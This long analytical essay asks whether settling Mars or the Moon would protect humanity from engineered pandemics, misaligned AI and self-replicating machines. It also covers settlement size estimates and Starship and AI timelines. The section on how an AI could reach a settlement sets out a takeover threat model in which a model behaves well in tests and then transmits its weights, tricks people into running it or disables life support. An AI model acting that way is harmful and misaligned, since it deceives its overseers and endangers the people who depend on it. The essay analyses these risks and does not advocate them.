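One of the main reasons for expecting the danger to end is that a safe superintelligence might remove the other risks. Thorstad leaves this out, saying only that the question is too complicated for his paper. If a superintelligence did remove those risks, the time of perils could be short even without settling other worlds, and much would depend on whether the first superintelligence was safe.

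Thorstad also considers whether a growing civilisation would change the result. If people spread at a steady speed in every direction, the volume of space they occupied would grow with the cube of time, and the value of each century might grow at the same rate. At a constant 20 per cent risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 centuries like the present one, instead of a tenth of one. This figure assumes that the expansion begins at once. Thorstad doubts that such growth is realistic, because demographers expect the world's population to shrink and few societies would send ships in every direction for thousands of years.

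A better reply from advocates of settlement is that a lasting settlement would also reduce the risk in every later century. In the first example, where all the AI risk is shared, permanently lowering the risk from 13.0 to 10.1 per cent would add about two centuries to the expected length of humanity's future. Halving the AI risk would add less than half a century if the reduction lasted only for this century, but about four and a half centuries if it were permanent. If half the AI risk were local, a permanent second world would add nearly ten centuries. These gains are far from astronomical, but they would justify a great deal of effort if a settlement could survive without Earth.

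## Which of the three dangers would reach another planet

Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that settling other worlds protects humanity only from dangers that strike each world independently. Disease, war, tyranny and a permanent commitment to bad values are partly shared, he writes, so when one strikes a planet, it becomes somewhat more likely to strike the others. He thinks misaligned AI and vacuum collapse are almost completely shared. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

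Gottlieb points out that how far two settlements share a risk depends on the distance and contact between them. It also depends on how the catastrophe starts. Ord's list has a single entry for disease, but someone who released a virus to kill everyone might try to get it to Mars, whereas nobody would be trying to send one that had escaped from a laboratory.

If q is the chance that a danger kills everyone on Earth, and s is the chance that it then kills everyone in a settlement too, the chance that it kills everyone in both places is q × s. Using Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics as q, the result is 0.3 per cent when s is 10 per cent and 3 per cent when s is 90 per cent.

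It is easy to guess s too low by thinking of typical epidemics, most of which could not kill everyone on Earth and would never reach Mars. A disease that had reached every remote island, submarine and polar station would already have spread despite considerable isolation, so it would be more likely than most to reach Mars too.

### A voyage as quarantine

In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from places with plague wait a month before entering. The usual wait later grew to 40 days, *quaranta giorni* in Italian, the origin of the word "quarantine". A journey to Mars would make everyone wait much longer. Gottlieb notes that the Mariner 7 probe took 128 days to get there in 1969, and it flew past without stopping. People travelling on present rockets would need six months or more.

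Most dangerous infections cause symptoms far sooner, usually within four days for influenza, two weeks for Covid and three weeks for Ebola. A passenger who caught one of them on the day of departure would fall ill with at least five months of the voyage left.

A disease could last longer by passing from one passenger to another, but a fast one would soon run out of people to infect. Suppose a ship carries 100 passengers with no immunity, each case at first infects five others, and two weeks pass between one case and the next. Almost everyone would catch the disease within about ten weeks. By the time the ship arrived, most passengers would have died or recovered. A disease slow enough to last the whole voyage would normally be slow on Earth too, giving people there time to isolate themselves.

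Radio warnings of an outbreak would also reach settlers within minutes, months before any infected passengers could, so the settlers would have time to prepare a separate building for new arrivals. In early 2020, by contrast, infected passengers crossed oceans in hours, often before anyone at their destination could test for the virus.

The timing of launches also helps keep diseases from reaching Mars. Ships might leave over a period of about a month in each 26-month launch cycle. Suppose a new disease starts at a random time and spreads unnoticed for U months, and launches stop as soon as somebody notices it. The chance that it could board a ship is roughly (U + 1)/26, which is 8 per cent if it goes unnoticed for one month, 27 per cent for six months and 100 per cent for 25 months.

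The Moon is only about three days away, so a settlement there would need a rule to quarantine new arrivals. In 1969, NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for 21 days in case they had brought back lunar microbes. But a diver had already opened their capsule in the Pacific, so any microbes on board could have escaped. A long voyage is a more reliable quarantine than a rule because nobody can forget it or make an exception.

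### Attacks and hidden infections

A settlement on Mars would therefore protect well against a laboratory accident, and accidents may account for a large part of the risk from engineered pathogens. Thorstad doubts that it would protect against people who set out to kill everyone, since anyone able to reach all of Earth could probably reach Mars too.

Such attackers might hide a sample of the pathogen in the cargo instead of infecting a passenger. The length of the voyage would then not matter, because a stored sample has no incubation period. Or they might radio the pathogen's genetic sequence to an accomplice in the settlement who had the equipment to make it.

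Either plan would give them another chance to fail or be caught. Everything bound for Mars would pass through a few launch sites, whereas a terrorist on Earth can choose among thousands of airports. Inspectors could sterilise much of the cargo, as NASA did with its two Viking landers in the 1970s by baking them at about 112°C for more than a day. A settlement could also keep its DNA-making equipment in one locked room, which nobody can do for a whole planet. Its buildings would have airlocks between them, and its residents would have to monitor their air constantly to stay alive.

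Few attackers would want to go so far. Most terrorists have enemies on Earth and supporters they hope will survive. Exceptions include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which believed the world was about to end and killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried and failed to make biological weapons, despite having trained scientists and plenty of money.

Infections that stay hidden are a better argument for Thorstad's view. Without treatment, HIV takes about ten years on average to cause AIDS, and it had been spreading for decades before doctors first described the disease in 1981. If a pathogen spread through the air, caused no symptoms for three years and then killed nearly everybody, ships would carry it to Mars before anyone knew it existed. This is also the kind of disease most likely to kill everyone on Earth, because nobody would know to hide from it.

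No known disease behaves like this, and a designer would have to combine easy spread, long delay and near-certain death in one organism without being able to test it properly. Laboratories would also have several years during the delay to find an unfamiliar sequence in sewage or in a routine blood sample. Passengers to Mars would probably have more medical tests than almost anyone else, so it would be sensible to check their blood for unknown genetic material too.

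Even if mirror bacteria were released by accident, they would be harder to keep off another planet than most germs. They might live in a ship's water tanks without making anybody ill, so a long voyage without illness would not prove that the ship was clean. Tests for ordinary DNA could also miss them, because the enzymes that copy DNA for these tests do not work on mirror-image DNA. Settlers would need other tests, designed before the first ship left a contaminated Earth.

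Suppose that half of Ord's 1 in 30 comes from accidents, with s at 10 per cent, and half from attacks, with s at 60 per cent. The average value of s is then 35 per cent, and the chance of losing both worlds to a pathogen is about 1.2 per cent. Both values of s are guesses, but on these figures a second world that could survive without Earth would remove roughly two-thirds of the extinction risk from engineered disease.

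### What Hassabis told Musk

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years earlier, visited Elon Musk's rocket factory. Over lunch Musk said he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless.

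Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, tells the story a little differently. Musk said he wanted to preserve human consciousness in case of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, and Musk said nothing for almost a minute. Isaacson leaves out the remark about machines following people to Mars. In both accounts Musk soon invested in DeepMind, and Isaacson adds that he put in $5 million to monitor its work.

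In June 2014 Musk made the objection himself, telling a television interviewer, "The A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly" (quoted in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*). That October he said that Mars would not be a good escape route because the catastrophe would probably follow people into space (Geier 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*).

But in 2023 Musk's fear of AI made him more eager to go to Mars. Isaacson describes him wondering how long people had to build a lasting colony there before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. This makes sense only if the AI might leave Mars alone, or at least take a long time to get there. More recently Musk has suggested that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still worries about its safety, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological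 Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) If that happened, the AI would not need to follow people to other planets, because they would have sent it there themselves.

### How an AI could reach a settlement

An AI might well be in the settlement from the first day. Wilkins (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* that Hassabis predicted in 2025 that artificial general intelligence would let people start to colonise the galaxy in 2030. The date looks much too early, but settlers probably would rely on AI to design their habitats and run their air supply. Gottlieb also expects that people will develop superintelligence, if they do at all, before they settle space or at about the same time.

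Settlers would probably use the same AI models as people on Earth, since they could hardly afford to train their own. Every copy of a model has the same training and therefore the same faults. If a model behaved well in tests but acted against people once it had enough power, copies on both planets might do so without communicating. In that case, cutting the radio link after trouble began on Earth would not protect the settlers.

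An AI that was not already in the settlement could send itself by radio or laser. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data to Earth by laser at 25 million bits a second from 226 million kilometres away, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, the model would arrive in less than four days. Thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. The AI would still have to trick somebody into running the file, or break into a computer that could run it.

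Distance protects settlers from AI much less than it protects them from disease. News of an epidemic reaches Mars months before an infected ship can. But an AI that has taken over can send its own signal at the speed of light, so the signal can arrive as soon as news of the takeover. The same is true between stars, where settlers would have plenty of warning of an attack by ship but none of an attack by radio.

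An AI that controlled the settlement's computers might not need weapons to kill the settlers, because people on Mars, unlike people on Earth, could not breathe for long without power. Robots would probably do much of the outdoor work, and Isaacson writes that the goal for AI includes machines that can work on the surface of Mars. The AI could then disable the air supply with the robots that normally repaired it.

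If every other route failed, an AI that controlled Earth could build spacecraft. Its machines would need no food, air or return journey, so the trip would be much easier for them than for settlers. The AI could also wait, so a settlement that kept out radio signals for 50 years would still have to stop any spacecraft that arrived later.

Software can do harm on two planets without having any aims of its own. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. A similar fault in life-support software could kill settlers who had installed the same update. People might also use an obedient AI as a weapon. A cyberattack could reach Mars in minutes, but only attackers who had a quarrel with the settlers would send it there.

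### Whether an AI would bother

If an AI killed people to stop them from interfering, a settlement on Mars would threaten it more than an uncontacted tribe would, because the settlers would have computers and might build a second superintelligence to oppose it. If the AI wanted resources, it would have no reason to stop at Earth, because Mars and the asteroids contain vast amounts of metal and rock.

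One commenter on the political scientist Matthew Rendall's essay *Space settlement and the time of perils* thought it very unlikely that every misaligned AI would want to hunt down the last few people, and later asked why an AI would bother to kill the isolated inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. Many of the possible answers, such as turning everything into computing power, would also apply to a colony on Pluto. This is a good argument against relying on an AI's indifference. An AI too indifferent to pursue people on Mars might also leave survivors on Earth, in which case humanity's survival would not depend on the settlement.

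In some cases settlers might still be the only survivors. An AI indifferent to people could poison or overheat the Earth with its industry, and Mars would be safe until that industry spread there. An AI might also kill everyone on Earth and then stop working because it could not maintain its power stations.

On the figures used earlier, a second world as robust as Earth does more good than halving the AI risk if a little more than a fifth of that risk is confined to Earth. Nobody has measured that share, but it is probably less than a fifth, because it includes only cases where an AI is capable and thorough enough to kill everyone on Earth but then fails or stops before reaching the next planet.

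### Settlements that cut contact

Rendall argues that even misaligned AI might not reach every settlement, because some might not receive its messages. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and would want little to do with it. Others might settle specifically to preserve humanity and would deliberately cut contact. He admits that their controls would be imperfect, since even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at persuading people to listen. But a settlement might have its own superintelligence to block the signals. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to succeed for humanity to have a long future.

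He also imagines settlements that give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time. That might work on a planet with breathable air, but on Mars the settlers would die within days.

The commenter who mentioned North Sentinel Island objected that an AI bent on killing people would not need anyone to receive a message, because sending an automated killer probe is far easier than sending a human colony. Rendall answered that an AI or a government would need strange motives to attack hermits. He also expected distance to favour the defenders, who might see a probe coming and would not have to project power across space. The commenter replied that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do so throughout the solar system, because everywhere else is much less habitable and settlements there would be more fragile. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto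 in about ten years.

The commenter's argument is more convincing for settlements near the Sun. The defenders would have to stop every probe for as long as the AI kept sending them, and they would have only a small colony's industry while the AI had a whole planet's. A single probe that broke a habitat's air seal might be enough. Rendall's reply is more convincing for settlements around other stars, where an attack would take many years to arrive.

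In the discussion Rendall supposed there were ten settlements in the solar system. If each had a 10 per cent chance of cutting contact in time and surviving, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. But machines able to destroy one hidden settlement could probably destroy the others. If there were an 80 per cent chance that the AI sent such machines and that they killed everyone, the chance of survival would fall to a fifth of 65 per cent, or 13 per cent. More settlements could raise it to at most 20 per cent.

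Cutting radio contact to keep out an AI would also block news of an epidemic. A very slow link would be a reasonable compromise. At 100 bits a second, about as fast as a person reads aloud, Earth could send plain warnings, but a terabyte would take more than 2,500 years. A small malicious program might still get through in a day, so people would have to read the messages without letting a computer run anything in them. Even then, the AI could use the messages to deceive the readers.

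Settlers would have to set up all these restrictions before any sign of danger and do without software from Earth, which would be hard for a colony that still needed help with medicine, spare parts and repairs. People can also believe that systems are isolated when they are not. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

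### Replicators in space

Self-replicating machines that fed on living matter would have little chance of leaving Earth naturally. Wind could spread them around the planet, but escaping Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11 kilometres a second, more than 80 times the wind speed of the strongest tornado. Asteroid impacts can throw rocks from one planet to another, and people have found several hundred pieces of Mars on Earth. But the journey usually takes hundreds of thousands of years or more, and only a very large impact could launch rock from Earth.

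A machine that escaped from a laboratory would therefore need a ship to carry it and fuel when it arrived. Mars has no known life, so a machine that got its energy by burning living matter could use only the settlers, their crops and their stores as fuel. The thin air also contains almost no oxygen, so the machine would soon stop working outdoors.

If a settlement contained 1,000 tonnes of living matter, one tiny self-copying machine could use it up in 77 doublings, compared with 109 for all the living matter on Earth. A machine that started copying during the voyage would probably destroy the ship before it arrived, so the main danger would be one that stayed inactive until landing. An accident would be very unlikely to produce such a machine, but an attacker could design one and hide it in the cargo, where a machine smaller than a bacterium would be even harder to find than a virus.

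Replicators that could cross space by themselves would have to mine rock, refine metals, make electronics, find energy away from Earth, and build rockets that could navigate to another world. They would also need shielding, because radiation would damage a molecular machine during months in space. The 1980 NASA study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* outlined a factory for the Moon that would start with about 100 tonnes of equipment and use lunar soil and sunlight to copy itself in a year. Nobody has built one, and it would not have been able to fly.

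If such machines ever existed, distance would offer little protection. In the discussion under Rendall's essay, one commenter feared robots that would mine a planet, copy themselves and move on to the next. Another replied that replicating robots built as weapons would have no particular advantage over peaceful ones. That is true if both sides start at the same time, but if the number of machines doubles every year, an attacker who starts five years earlier has 32 times as many.

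Machines that could choose a destination, fly there and overcome resistance would almost certainly need advanced AI to control them, so the danger from travelling replicators is mostly a danger from AI. The simple replicators that Joy feared might escape from a laboratory are the easiest of the three dangers to keep on one planet.

### How each danger rates by cause

These ratings apply to a settlement on Mars that no longer needs supplies from Earth. "Autonomous action" means that the pathogen, AI or machine spreads without anyone's help.

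| Danger | Cause | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Accident | Local | Symptoms and radio warnings would usually come months before an infected ship. Hidden infections and mirror bacteria are exceptions. |
| Pathogen | Attack | Partly shared | An attacker could send a sample or a hidden infection, but would need the motive and would have to get past inspections. |
| Pathogen | Autonomous action | Local | A pathogen cannot leave Earth without a ship. |
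| AI | Accident | Partly shared | Both worlds might run the same faulty software, but damage to Earth's environment would stay on Earth. |
| AI | Attack | Partly shared | A cyberattack could reach Mars in minutes, but many attackers would have no reason to harm settlers. |
| AI | Autonomous action | Shared | A misaligned AI could already be there, or could arrive by radio or spacecraft, and most motives for killing everyone on Earth would extend to Mars. |
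| Replicators | Accident | Local | Gravity and vacuum would stop them from spreading, and they would find almost nothing to eat on Mars. |
| Replicators | Attack | Partly shared | Someone could hide inactive machines in cargo, but would have to design them to survive the trip and feed inside a settlement. |
| Replicators | Autonomous action | Shared if they can travel, otherwise local | Machines able to build rockets and live on rock could reach any settlement, while simpler ones could not leave Earth. |

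## Whether a settlement could survive without Earth, and how soon

All these ratings assume a self-sufficient settlement, one that could survive and reproduce indefinitely without supplies from Earth. Nobody knows how to build one. If everyone on Earth died, settlers who still needed something from there, such as seals for their air pumps, would survive only until their supply ran out.

### What a partly independent settlement could do

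A settlement that could last some years without help would still be useful, because it could survive until ships returned if the interruption were temporary. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, mentions several events that might cut a settlement off. A war on Earth could destroy the launch sites, the settlers could quarrel with governments on Earth and declare independence, or a new government could tire of the cost.

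How long they could wait depends on their stores. Suppose they need 100 computers to control their air and water, and each lasts ten years, about the lifetime Salotti gives for modern equipment. They would replace ten a year, so 300 spares would last about 30 years, if the spares didn't decay in storage. The settlers would need a similar stock of every other part they could not make.

The settlers might also return to Earth and start again. A disease that killed everyone there would leave the air, the soil and many full warehouses, so the settlers would only have to survive on Mars until the pathogen died out. They would need a working ship, fuel made on Mars and a way to land without help. SpaceX's Starship currently lands between the mechanical arms of a tower in Texas. With nobody left to maintain the tower, the settlers would need a version of the ship with legs.

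This is a much easier goal than permanent independence, and it would protect humanity against many engineered diseases. It would do little against a misaligned AI that still controlled Earth when the settlement's spare parts ran out.

### How many people it would take

Published estimates of the minimum population run from 22 to a million, largely because their authors were answering different questions.

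Salotti, who works at the University of Bordeaux, compared the hours of work that settlers would need with the hours they would have. A Martian year contains about 16,500 hours. He sets aside ten hours a day for sleep, meals and washing, and makes an allowance for children and old people, which leaves an average of about 7,200 hours each. (He prints the share of time available as 31.25 per cent, but his assumptions give 43.75 per cent, and only the higher figure produces his result.)

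He then lists 31 activities, from farming to raising babies. For each one he estimates r, the hours a person living alone would need for it, and α, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the easier the work is to share. In a group of n people, each person's share of an activity is r/n^α hours. The group can survive if these shares add up to less than 7,200 hours.

One oxygen plant can serve everybody, so α is 0.7 for air, and each of 110 people spends a twenty-seventh of the time on it that a lone settler would. For farming, α is 0.3, and each person spends about a quarter of the lone settler's time. A lone settler would have to do some 59,000 hours of work in a year that has 16,500 hours, while in a group of 110 each person's share just fits into the time available.

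The answer depends heavily on the guesses. If all the work took 20 per cent longer, with leisure unchanged, the same formula would give about 170 people, and if it took twice as long, about 680. Some of the guesses also look optimistic. Under Salotti's figures, a group of 110 would have the labour of about five people to produce all the metal, another five to run the chemical industry and fewer than two to make solar cells. They would do this without computers or robots, which he excludes because they wear out quickly and would be hard to replace. He also assumes somebody has built the first base before the settlers arrive. He calls the result a rough estimate, and it is best read as a lower limit.

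The figure of 22 comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a mining colony week by week. Each settler had certain skills and one of four personality types, worked with others to produce food, water and air, and suffered when accidents happened or supplies ran short. According to *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*, 22 was the smallest starting group that kept at least ten members for 28 years, or fell below ten and recovered within 18 months.

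But these colonists get supplies from Earth. A ship is due every 78 weeks, though real launch opportunities come only every 26 months. It brings what appears to be enough food for everyone until the next ship, and sometimes four new people. The simulation is about whether a small crew can get along and cope with accidents, so it provides no evidence about whether a settlement could survive without Earth.

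Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida assumed a Martian population of one million and calculated that it could feed itself within 100 years, according to their publisher, Mary Ann Liebert (2019). The settlers would eat wheat, maize, sweet potatoes, crickets and chicken grown from cells. *How to Feed a Mars Colony of 1 Million People* assumes that about 6,900 crewed ships would bring a million immigrants over the century, that some 340,000 people would be born on Mars, and that the farms would fill 14,500 kilometres of tunnels 3.6 metres wide.

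That works out at about 150 ships in every launch window, each carrying 145 people, and 52 square metres of tunnel per person. The tunnels would need light, heat, pumps and people to repair them. Cannon told Discover that "the real challenge" is producing everything else from local materials.

Musk also puts the minimum for a self-sustaining civilisation at a million people, according to Universe Today's *What Will It Take To Feed A Million People On Mars?*. In his 2017 article he expected to reach that number 40 to 100 years after the first ship left. The figure is his judgement of how many people a complete industrial economy needs, and he gave no detailed calculation for it.

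| Estimate | People | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguello and colleagues | 22 | Whether a small crew can cope with stress and accidents | Survival without supply ships |
| Salotti | 110 | Whether settlers have enough hours for the work | Building the first base, and making computers or robots |
| Cannon and Britt | 1 million (assumed) | How soon settlers could grow all their food | Everything except food |
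| Musk | 1 million | The size of a full industrial economy | A detailed calculation |

The industrial economy is the hardest part and the least studied. Iceland has about 400,000 people, excellent schools and breathable air, yet it imports its cars, its computers and most of its medicines. Icelanders could make more for themselves if they had to, and settlers could manage with simpler machines. But people on Mars cannot live without electricity and airtight buildings, and both depend on long chains of other industries.

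Small groups also lose genetic variation by chance. A population of N breeding people loses about 1/(2N) of its variation each generation, so over ten generations a group of 22 would lose about a fifth and a group of 110 less than a twentieth. *Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey's view that long-term survival would take at least 5,000 people. Frozen sperm and embryos could probably solve most of this problem at little cost. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from freeze-dried sperm that spent nearly six years on the International Space Station.

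### Biosphere 2 and later trials

In September 1991 eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona that covered 1.3 hectares. It contained a farm, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean, and they meant to live for two years on what it produced.

Over 16 months the oxygen in the air inside Biosphere 2 fell from 20.9 per cent to 14.5 per cent. Since the building stands well above sea level, the crew were as short of oxygen as climbers at about 4,000 metres. They grew tired and slept badly. In January 1993 the managers pumped in oxygen from outside.

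Microbes in the soil were to blame. The builders had used very rich soil to help the crops, and the microbes in it used up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. They should have released a matching amount of carbon dioxide, but most of that was missing. Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues found it in the concrete, as they explained in *Oxygen loss in Biosphere 2* (1994). Carbon dioxide had reacted with calcium hydroxide in the bare walls:

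Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O.

The walls held carbon and oxygen that the plants would otherwise have recycled. Nobody had predicted this, and the oxygen loss took more than a year to become dangerous. On Mars, the crew would have had to make the extra oxygen themselves.

The crew also ran short of food. They grew about four-fifths of what they ate and lost a lot of weight. Most of the pollinating insects died out, while ants and cockroaches flourished. The building also took its electricity from outside, so it was never as independent as a Mars settlement would have to be.

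The managers responded to the failure by sealing the concrete, and a second crew in 1994 grew all its own food. A dispute over the project's management ended that trial after six months, so it could not show whether slower problems would have appeared.

Later trials have been smaller. At Beihang University in Beijing, two crews of four took turns living in a sealed laboratory called Lunar Palace 1 for 370 days, ending in May 2018. The university said the crews recycled about 98 per cent of their materials. If each person used ten kilograms of air, water and food a day, a settlement of 1,000 people with the same losses would have to replace 73 tonnes a year. Martian ice and air could supply much of that, but not replacements for worn-out machinery.

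NASA kept four volunteers in a mock Mars habitat in Houston for 378 days, until July 2024. The trial was mainly about health and teamwork. It didn't test a closed ecosystem, and the volunteers ate mostly stored food. No crew has lived for even five years in a sealed habitat that made its own air and food.

### Radiation, low gravity and children

The Curiosity rover measured a radiation dose of about 1.8 millisieverts a day on its way to Mars and 0.67 on the surface. NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career. A six-month voyage would use up more than half of that, and a settler without shielding would reach the limit about 14 months after landing.

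Settlers could avoid most of the surface radiation by living under a few metres of soil. Salotti suggests that some might prefer windows, even if that reduced their life expectancy by perhaps three to five years. Cancer usually kills people after their childbearing years, so radiation would make life on Mars shorter and less pleasant without necessarily ending the settlement. Its effect on fertility and unborn children is a bigger worry because nobody has measured it on Mars.

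Gravity on Mars is 38 per cent of Earth's, and on the Moon 17 per cent. In weightlessness, astronauts who don't exercise enough lose 1 per cent or more of the mineral in their hip bones each month. The Russian cosmonaut Valeri Polyakov spent 437 days in orbit and recovered well. But the longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon in 1972. Japanese researchers have kept mice on the space station in a centrifuge that imitates lunar gravity, and found that this largely prevented muscle wasting, though the muscle fibres still changed type. The result is mildly encouraging, but the mice were adults and did not stay long.

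No human pregnancy in space has been reported, and no mammal has gone from conception to adulthood there. Mouse embryos have developed normally on the space station for four days. No one knows whether a child could grow up healthy in Martian gravity, give birth there, or later stand up on Earth. If people could not grow up healthy or give birth there, a settlement could never be self-sufficient, however good its factories were.

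Researchers could learn a lot from mice, which produce a new generation in a few months, before risking any children. The final test would still take a human generation, and a responsible programme would probably wait until the first children reached adulthood before bringing up thousands more.

### The Weinersmiths' case for waiting

Gaps like these led the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith to argue against settling soon. They started *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts and became sceptics while researching it. They recommend spending decades studying reproduction, closed ecosystems and space law, then sending a large number of people at once. They also think Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after a nuclear war or severe climate change.

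The Weinersmiths are right about those disasters, since survivors on Earth would still have air to breathe. The comparison is less relevant to a disease that spared nobody or to a hostile AI, because either could kill everyone on Earth even if the land could still be farmed. For people worried about extinction, the Weinersmiths' more important point is that a small early settlement would depend on Earth and so would not save anyone for long.

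Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, takes the opposite view in *The New World on Mars* (2024). He expects a shortage of labour to make settlers inventive, as it did in early America, and thinks they could pay for imports by selling their inventions to Earth. This trade could plausibly get a town started, but a town that relied on it would still depend on Earth.

A better objection to waiting is that some of the research has to happen in space, because no laboratory on Earth can keep an animal in Martian gravity for months. A rotating space station or a small base on Mars could. The Weinersmiths' advice is compatible with building either, but it is a reason not to send families until the results are in.

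### What has flown by the end of 2026

Starship, the rocket meant to carry settlers, reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, although an engine failure cut the flight short. On the next flight, in November, the booster missed its planned return and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The upper stage circled the Earth 14 times, and on 14 November the arms of the launch tower caught it, the first such catch after an orbital flight.

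Starship can't carry enough fuel to go straight to the Moon, so tankers must refill it in orbit. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, reports that nobody has yet transferred fuel on that scale. Musk expects one lunar trip to need six or eight tanker launches, while a member of NASA's safety panel has suggested as many as 22.

Musk's dates have moved repeatedly. In 2017 he hoped to land people on Mars in 2024. In July 2026 he planned to do so within five years and to build a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten (TMTPost, *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, 2026). He also hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon in that time, but admitted that the number sounded outrageous, since only about a dozen have ever been there (Folk, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, 2026). By December he was hoping for an uncrewed Mars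 landing in five or six years. He has said that a city might take less than 10 years on the Moon and more than 20 on Mars (Kommersant, *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет*, 2026).

SpaceX has therefore put the Moon first. This should produce a settlement sooner but may make it harder for the settlement to become independent of Earth. Crops need carbon and nitrogen, and lunar soil contains very little of either. Because lunar nights last about 14 Earth days, Salotti expects farming there to need artificial light and much more energy, and thinks 110 people might not be enough for a settlement to survive.

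NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 (Dunn, 2026, *SpaceX launches its biggest Starship mega rocket yet on test flight*). Its next mission will only practise docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit, and the first landing has moved to 2028 (Chandra, 2026, *Artemis Rewritten*). China aims to land astronauts by 2030 but has not yet flown the full Long March-10 rocket it will need (Xinhua, 2026, *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors*). Its crew ship and lander will first fly without people (David, 2026, *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*).

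NASA also wants a $30 billion Moon base by 2036, according to Scientific American. NASA's *Moon Base Architecture Users Guide* (2026) divides the work into three phases, which would deliver about 4, 60 and 150 tonnes to the surface. People would live there continuously only in the last phase. The total, 214 tonnes in 73 landings, is about half the mass of the International Space Station, which still depends on regular cargo flights. NASA is planning a research station, and those figures give no sign of a town that could survive without Earth.

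Mars is further behind. Nothing much heavier than a one-tonne rover has landed there, and no spacecraft has returned. The best demonstration of using local resources is an experiment on the Perseverance rover that made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours.

### The AI timetable

Forecasts for AI are much shorter, particularly from the people who build it. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sees a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, before 2028. His co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects AI to meet it within two or three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

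| Period | Plans for space | Forecasts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2027 | NASA practises docking with lunar landers | Legg's 65 per cent chance of Minimal AGI |
| 2028–2029 | NASA lands people on the Moon | Hassabis's date for artificial general intelligence |
| 2030–2033 | China lands people on the Moon; Starship lands on Mars without a crew | Safety leaders' median for AI that can do over 90 per cent of jobs (2033) |
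| 2034–2036 | NASA finishes its Moon base; Musk has a city on the Moon | |
| After 2046 | Musk has a city on Mars | Broader expert panel's median for artificial general intelligence (2050) |

The AI dates are forecasts of ability, not of catastrophe. Legg and Hassabis have reasons to be optimistic about their own field, but Musk has at least as much reason to be optimistic about rockets, and his record on dates is poor. Even if all the dates slipped by the same number of years, most of these forecasts would still put very capable AI well before a city on Mars. Only the broader panel's median date is about the same as Musk's date for a city, which would still have to become independent of Earth.

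### Garrett's argument about other civilisations

The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks this order of events may be universal. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* (2024), he proposes that AI is the "great filter", a barrier that stops almost every form of life from reaching the stage where others could notice it. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

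He argues that AI advances quickly because it depends mainly on computation and can help to improve itself. Space travel advances more slowly because it is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. He expects superintelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. If the same is true everywhere, most civilisations die out because they develop their most dangerous technology while still living on one planet.

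He tests this against the evidence with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are now sending out radio signals. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets where life begins, and then by L, the number of years a civilisation keeps transmitting. With optimistic values for the fractions, the result is about 0.01 × L. If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, there would be only one or two in the galaxy at any time, so it would not be surprising that we have detected no signals.

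The silence is weak evidence for the theory because many other theories would also explain it. Garrett notes that biologists often suggest far smaller values for the chances of life and intelligence. If their combined value is one in a million instead of his one in ten, the number of civilisations falls to 0.0000001 × L. The galaxy would then be nearly empty even if civilisations lasted a million years and AI played no part.

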